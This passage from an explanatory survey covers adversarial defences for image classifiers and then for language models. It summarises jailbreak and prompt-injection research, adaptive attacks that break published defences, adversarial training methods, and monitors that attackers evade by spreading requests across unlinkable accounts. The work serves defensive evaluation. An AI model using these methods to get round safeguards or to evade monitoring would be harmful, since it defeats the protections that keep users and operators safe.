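*Gradient Confusion*, a later defence by Javeri and colleagues, chooses the altered scores with the model's own gradients in mind. Let $f$ be the true margin and $\tilde f$ the margin that the attacker computes from the altered probabilities $\tilde y$. The owner looks for the $\tilde y$ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

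where $\hat y$ stands for the true probabilities and ξ limits the distortion. The toy classifier, with margin $2a + b - 1$, has the gradient $(2, 1)$. If the scores suggested $(-1, 2)$ instead, an attacker at $(0.6, 0.3)$ would raise $a$ and lower $b$ by 0.2 each, and the true margin would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

The altered scores determine the gradient they are supposed to distort, so Javeri and colleagues solve an approximate version of the problem that uses the original model's gradients. A final correction restores the label in the rare cases where the alteration changes it. The method adds about 15% to the time per query. It also requires the model's parameters, so a company that only rents its model can use AAA but not this method.

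Javeri and colleagues compared six options on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The first three attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, while BruSLe could change only a limited number of pixels.

| Defence | Square | SignHunter | Bandit | BruSLe | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 79.8 | – |
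| Input noise | 80.5 | 66.5 | 41.5 | 82.9 | 1.0 |
| Output noise | 64.1 | 38.8 | 47.7 | 68.6 | 0.6 |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3 | 21.1 | 25.1 | 51.8 | 0 |
| AAA, sine | 43.4 | 32.1 | 38.1 | 66.8 | 0.1 |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 38.6 | 0 |

Gradient Confusion did best against three of the four attacks. Square Attack's successes against it took only 11 queries on average, so the attack seems to have either succeeded almost immediately or failed. AAA did better than Gradient Confusion on an ImageNet vision transformer. Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of images against AAA and 33.8% against Gradient Confusion, while SignHunter succeeded on 15.1% and 21.4%, respectively.

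It isn't clear why the method works so well. Javeri and colleagues prove that the probability that a small random step misleads the attacker is roughly the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. They measured average angles of 25 to 28 degrees during attacks on CIFAR-10 images, and often about 50 degrees on ImageNet. These angles correspond to error rates of about 15% and 28%, lower than the 39% estimated earlier for input noise of 0.02 and steps of 0.01. An attacker who followed a gradient 50 degrees off would still lower the true margin. The measurement may be incomplete, because it gives angles close to zero for AAA, which reverses the slope over part of its range.

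The evaluation included only two adaptive attacks, both based on Square Attack and run against the vision transformer. One averaged ten answers to each query, and the other was the Pendulum attack.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2 | 23.6 | 36.2 |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion. The defence always gives the same answer to the same image, so averaging wastes nine queries out of ten. Both attacks did worse against it than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. Gradient Confusion's lead over random logit scaling is therefore only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 images. An attack that models how the owner chooses the scores would be a much better test.

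### Attackers who ignore the scores

All of these defences except output noise leave the labels unchanged, so an attacker who uses only labels has the same task as before. Robust accuracy against query attackers therefore can't be higher than the undefended model's accuracy against label-only attackers.

Chen and colleagues accept that AAA doesn't stop label-only attacks, but argue that these need too many queries to matter in practice. As evidence, they ran a label-only attack called RamBo on the undefended CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 queries. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, it left accuracy almost unchanged at 94.1%. But under a budget of 2.5, it cut accuracy to 10.4%, whereas the score-based Square Attack left the model with AAA at 63.5%. An attacker with the larger budget would therefore do much better to ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, against which AAA gives no protection.

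Label-only attacks have also become much faster since 2022. Half of DPAttack's successes against an ordinary ImageNet network, for example, took 44 queries or fewer. Altering the scores would not have slowed DPAttack, because it uses only the predicted label. Altering the scores also does not stop white-box attackers, or transfer attackers who submit a finished adversarial example.

### What customers lose

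Some customers need the scores. A hospital might send a scan to a specialist whenever the model's confidence is below 90%, and a company might use low confidence to spot images unlike anything in the training data. These customers care whether the scores are *calibrated*, for example whether about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

AAA has the best record here, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.5%. But it includes temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all the logits by a fixed number, and Chen and colleagues compare it with a model without that correction. The owner could probably get most of the improvement by using temperature scaling without altering the margin.

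Errors on individual images can also be large even when the average is good. If the reported margin is 0.1, the top class can't have a probability above 52.5%, even if the true margin is 5.9 and the model is almost certain. AAA's optimisation has to compromise between the two aims here. Images with much larger margins are distorted less, because their confidence stays close to 100% whichever margin in the interval the service reports. The distortion therefore falls mainly on images the model is less certain about, where customers have most reason to look at the score.

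With the narrower range, random logit scaling raised the calibration gap of a CIFAR-10 network from 2.7% to 4.0%. It also gives different confidences for the same image, so the hospital's scan might go to a specialist on one submission and not on the next. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that the method suits services whose customers mainly need the label.

Gradient Confusion distorts the scores most. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with 14 for AAA, 16.5 for random logit scaling and 5.5 for input noise. Javeri and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, which should limit the shift to 25 points. The average exceeds this limit, probably because the method rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

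### Gradient masking on purpose

These defences are gradient masking by design, since they mislead the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues say that AAA doesn't improve robustness to white-box attackers, and warn that it would raise a model's AutoAttack result "in an undesirable manner". The 2018 critique of obfuscated gradients concerned defences presented as robust to white-box attacks, so it doesn't apply to defences meant only to slow down score-based attackers. These defences still have to work against attackers who know how they alter the scores.

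Masking is a reasonable choice if the owner keeps the parameters private, attackers can't easily build a good substitute, and query limits are strict enough to hinder label-only attacks. The last condition is now hard to meet when some label-only attacks need only a few dozen queries. Owners also have a simpler alternative, which is to return no scores at all. Altered scores can't give attackers less information than the label alone, so they make sense only when customers need some indication of confidence and can tolerate errors in it. (AdvMind's altered answers serve another purpose, which is to reveal the attacker's target.)

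An owner can also combine altered scores with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding AAA to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries from 67.4% to 80.1%, with no further loss of clean accuracy. An attacker who ignores or decodes the altered scores would cancel that gain, but would still have fewer adversarial examples to find because of the adversarial training.

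## The same question for language models

A large language model reads a text, called a prompt, and writes a continuation. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a defence must prevent harmful answers rather than the wrong labels it had to prevent in image classifiers. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training is a *jailbreak*. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker other than the user plants text in an email or a web page, and the model follows it instead of the user's instructions.

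Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the same three levels of access as for images, except that the most limited attackers see the model's text output instead of a label. The worst-case argument still holds for true robustness, because anyone with the parameters can send prompts to their own copy. But the argument also assumes that both attackers work within the same budget and that the attack in the white-box test is close to the strongest possible, and these conditions are much harder to meet for language models.

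### No budget and poor gradients

A jailbreaker may send any text, while an image attacker has to stay close to a given picture. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, lists this among the main differences between the two problems. It adds that adversarial training restricts what a language model may write, whereas for images it makes the model's answers change more smoothly.

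Without an agreed budget, a white-box test may cover one kind of prompt while real attackers send another. The published robustness is then too high. This can be counted as a failure of premise 2, because the test had an unstated limit, or of premise 4, because the attack searched the set of all prompts badly.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the model's answers, and it agreed with human judges 93.2% of the time. With the cruder measures that earlier papers used, changing the length of the answers could change the success rate by up to 30%.

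Gradients are also less useful. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with a different one. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may be little help in predicting the effect of a larger one, as with the rippled margin in the toy example. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

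*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by removing the gradient-based part of a white-box attack. The attack's average success rate rose from 42.7% to 88%. Another implementation choice, unrelated to gradients, could reduce the rate to 9.3%. A tester who got either detail wrong would have greatly overestimated the system's robustness.

### Training against one gradient attack

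In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained a language model against GCG, a gradient attack that they considered the most effective against robust models. Like adversarial training on images, their method, R2D2, keeps updating the attacks against the current model. Running GCG from scratch took 20 minutes per prompt, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved a few of them at each training step. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

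For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful answer $t$ and a fixed refusal $r$, the training loss includes

$$-\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f_\theta(r \mid x),$$

where $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $t$. The first term is about 2.3 when the harmful answer has a probability of 90% and about 0.1 when it has 10%. The second term rewards the refusal. A third term, for ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

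The table compares the trained model with Zephyr, a similar model without safety training. It gives attack success rates in per cent over 400 harmful requests.

| Attack | Access to the target | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Parameters | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | Parameters | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| GCG, transferred | None | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Known human jailbreaks | None | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| TAP, transferred | None | 69.3 | 54.3 |
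| PAIR | Queries | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | Queries | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 stopped nearly all the gradient attacks, including GCG prompts computed on other models, and most previously published jailbreaks. It barely affected TAP, which only needs to query the model. On the 200 most straightforward requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

The model's robustness was 94.5% against GCG, but white-box attackers can also run TAP, so its true white-box robustness was at most 39.2%. GCG was a weak white-box test here, as were the white-box tests of the masked image models.

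A buyer who relied on GCG could also have chosen the wrong model. Llama 2 7B Chat is the same size as R2D2, and its developer trained it with several rounds of human testing. GCG succeeded against it 32.5% of the time, so R2D2 looked far safer by that measure. But PAIR and TAP each succeeded only 9.3% of the time against the Llama model, which is about a fifth of PAIR's rate against R2D2 and a sixth of TAP's.

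Mazeika and colleagues point out that R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggest training on several different attacks. Image models trained on single-step perturbations had a similar problem, but a stronger gradient attack was available for them, whereas GCG was the strong attack for language models in 2024.

### Gradient, search and human attackers

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

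Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a gradient attack, reinforcement learning, an automated search, and people. They ran the gradient attack on only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. That result gives no reason to think gradient attacks are weaker. A stronger objection to them is how many queries they need. Nasr and colleagues report that a standard run of the gradient attack GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one prompt. Their own search attack was limited to 800 queries and usually needed far fewer, though on different tasks.

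Three of the defences relied on training. Two of them, Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injections, failed in every test against reinforcement-learning attacks. Those attacks used the model's probabilities for particular pieces of text, so a customer who sees only the finished answer couldn't run them in the same form. The search attack needed less access, working mainly from the system's visible output, plus the filter's scores when a filter was present.

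The third trained defence, MetaSecAlign, allows a direct comparison because it is a version of Llama-3.3 70B with extra training. The next table gives results on prompt injections for MetaSecAlign, GPT-5 Mini and a separate filter called PIGuard. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed when it was not under attack. The median number of queries covers successful attacks only.

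| System | Usefulness | Fixed attack prompts | Search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign and PIGuard | 38.1% | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard | 53.6% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

MetaSecAlign stopped most of the fixed prompts, which are in effect a transfer attack because they were written for other systems. Its training did little against the search attack beyond raising the number of queries from 14 to 37. Adding the filter helped more, but the system then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would also raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

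People did better still. More than 500 took part in a competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attack attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because it sets the best of many people against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, the result suggests that standard automated white-box tests can miss attacks that people would find, because they leave out the human ingenuity that a white-box attacker could also use.

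Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences with early adversarial training on images, which used weak or ready-made perturbations. They argue that only training with the attack inside the loop has produced real robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used. R2D2 was trained this way, and its results fit that limit very well. On images, an ℓ∞ budget at least defines a set of changes to train against, but nobody has an equivalent for text.

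### Training on a wider range of prompts

Two defences from 2026 try to train the model on a wider range of inputs. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from the fact that adversarially trained models still answer harmful requests after simple rewording. Ideally, the trainer would average the worst-case loss over all natural prompts, but in practice they use a fixed set. The inner maximisation here finds the worst case near each prompt in the set by changing the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it misses a reworded request that is far from all of them.

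They therefore used a second language model to write varied, natural prompts that were likely to draw harmful answers. They generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective, and ran adversarial training around each one. They report considerably better robustness than earlier training methods achieved, in tests that included GCG and PAIR.

Their explanation fits the R2D2 results fairly well. They argue that gradient attacks tend to find prompts that exploit one model's peculiarities, while natural prompts work on many models because those models learned from similar text. But prompts from gradient attacks can transfer too. In the 2024 tests, GCG prompts computed on other models succeeded against Zephyr almost as often as those computed on Zephyr itself.

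Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on the generated prompts differs from that on natural ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated prompts are from natural ones on average. With $M = 1$ and ε = 0.1, the difference could be as large as 0.2. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true distribution of natural prompts is unknown. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes the distribution the theorem describes. Finally, the bound applies to an average over natural prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

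*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains against a black-box attacker instead. The attacker is a second model that learns by reinforcement to get harmful answers, without examples of known jailbreaks. The defended model then learns to refuse the prompts that worked. Reinforcement learning alone raised its refusal rate on those prompts from 0% to 48%. A second stage trained the defended model on its own best refusals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations.

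They tested the result with five attacks that neither model had seen, all of which they class as black-box. Each answer received a harm score from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. The average score fell by 43.2%. Against PAIR, which adjusts its prompts after each refusal, it fell by only 20% to 28%. Another attack's score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two benchmarks.

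An otherwise identical model trained on a single family of attacks did not generalise in this way, so variety seems to help. The model trained on varied attacks refused none of 100 harmless requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The R2D2 model had scored 6.0, half a point below a comparable model without adversarial training.

Both 2026 defences narrow the gap between the attacks used in training and those used against the model later, but the PAIR result shows that much of it remains. The main tests in both papers used published attacks. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against such attacks, so a search designed for the two 2026 defences might well succeed much more often.

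### Watching more than one request

Like the stateful detectors for images, a language-model service can keep past requests and check them for signs of an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) advises operators to look for near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused, and treats high similarity among them as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. It also recommends watching for sudden changes in what a user asks for, such as a move from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

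Similarity is harder to judge for text than for pixels, since two requests can have the same meaning and few words in common. Honest users also rephrase a question after an unjustified refusal, perhaps several times. And the monitor has to react quickly. The image detector of 2019 needed 50 earlier queries for comparison, while the search attack in the table above succeeded after a median of 14 queries against the undefended Llama model. (Prompt injections are harder to catch this way, because an attacker who has tested the text elsewhere can send the victim's system only the finished version.)

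Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most services still judge each request by itself. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes the usual monitor as another language model that reads the current conversation and rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 1. Such monitors generally recognise misuse within one conversation but can miss it when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

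Researchers have therefore built monitors that examine more than one request. Some follow a whole dialogue and step in before the model gives the answer that would complete a harmful task. Others compare requests from all users. Some of these group similar conversations across accounts and pass suspicious groups on for closer checks, while others match each request with earlier ones that seem to have the same purpose.

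False alarms limit how strict any of these monitors can be, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 from attackers and about 1,000 from honest users. Linking requests across accounts gives the monitor more evidence, if the links are right. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that monitoring across requests does not reliably stop attackers who can retry under identities the service cannot link, without also refusing too many honest users.
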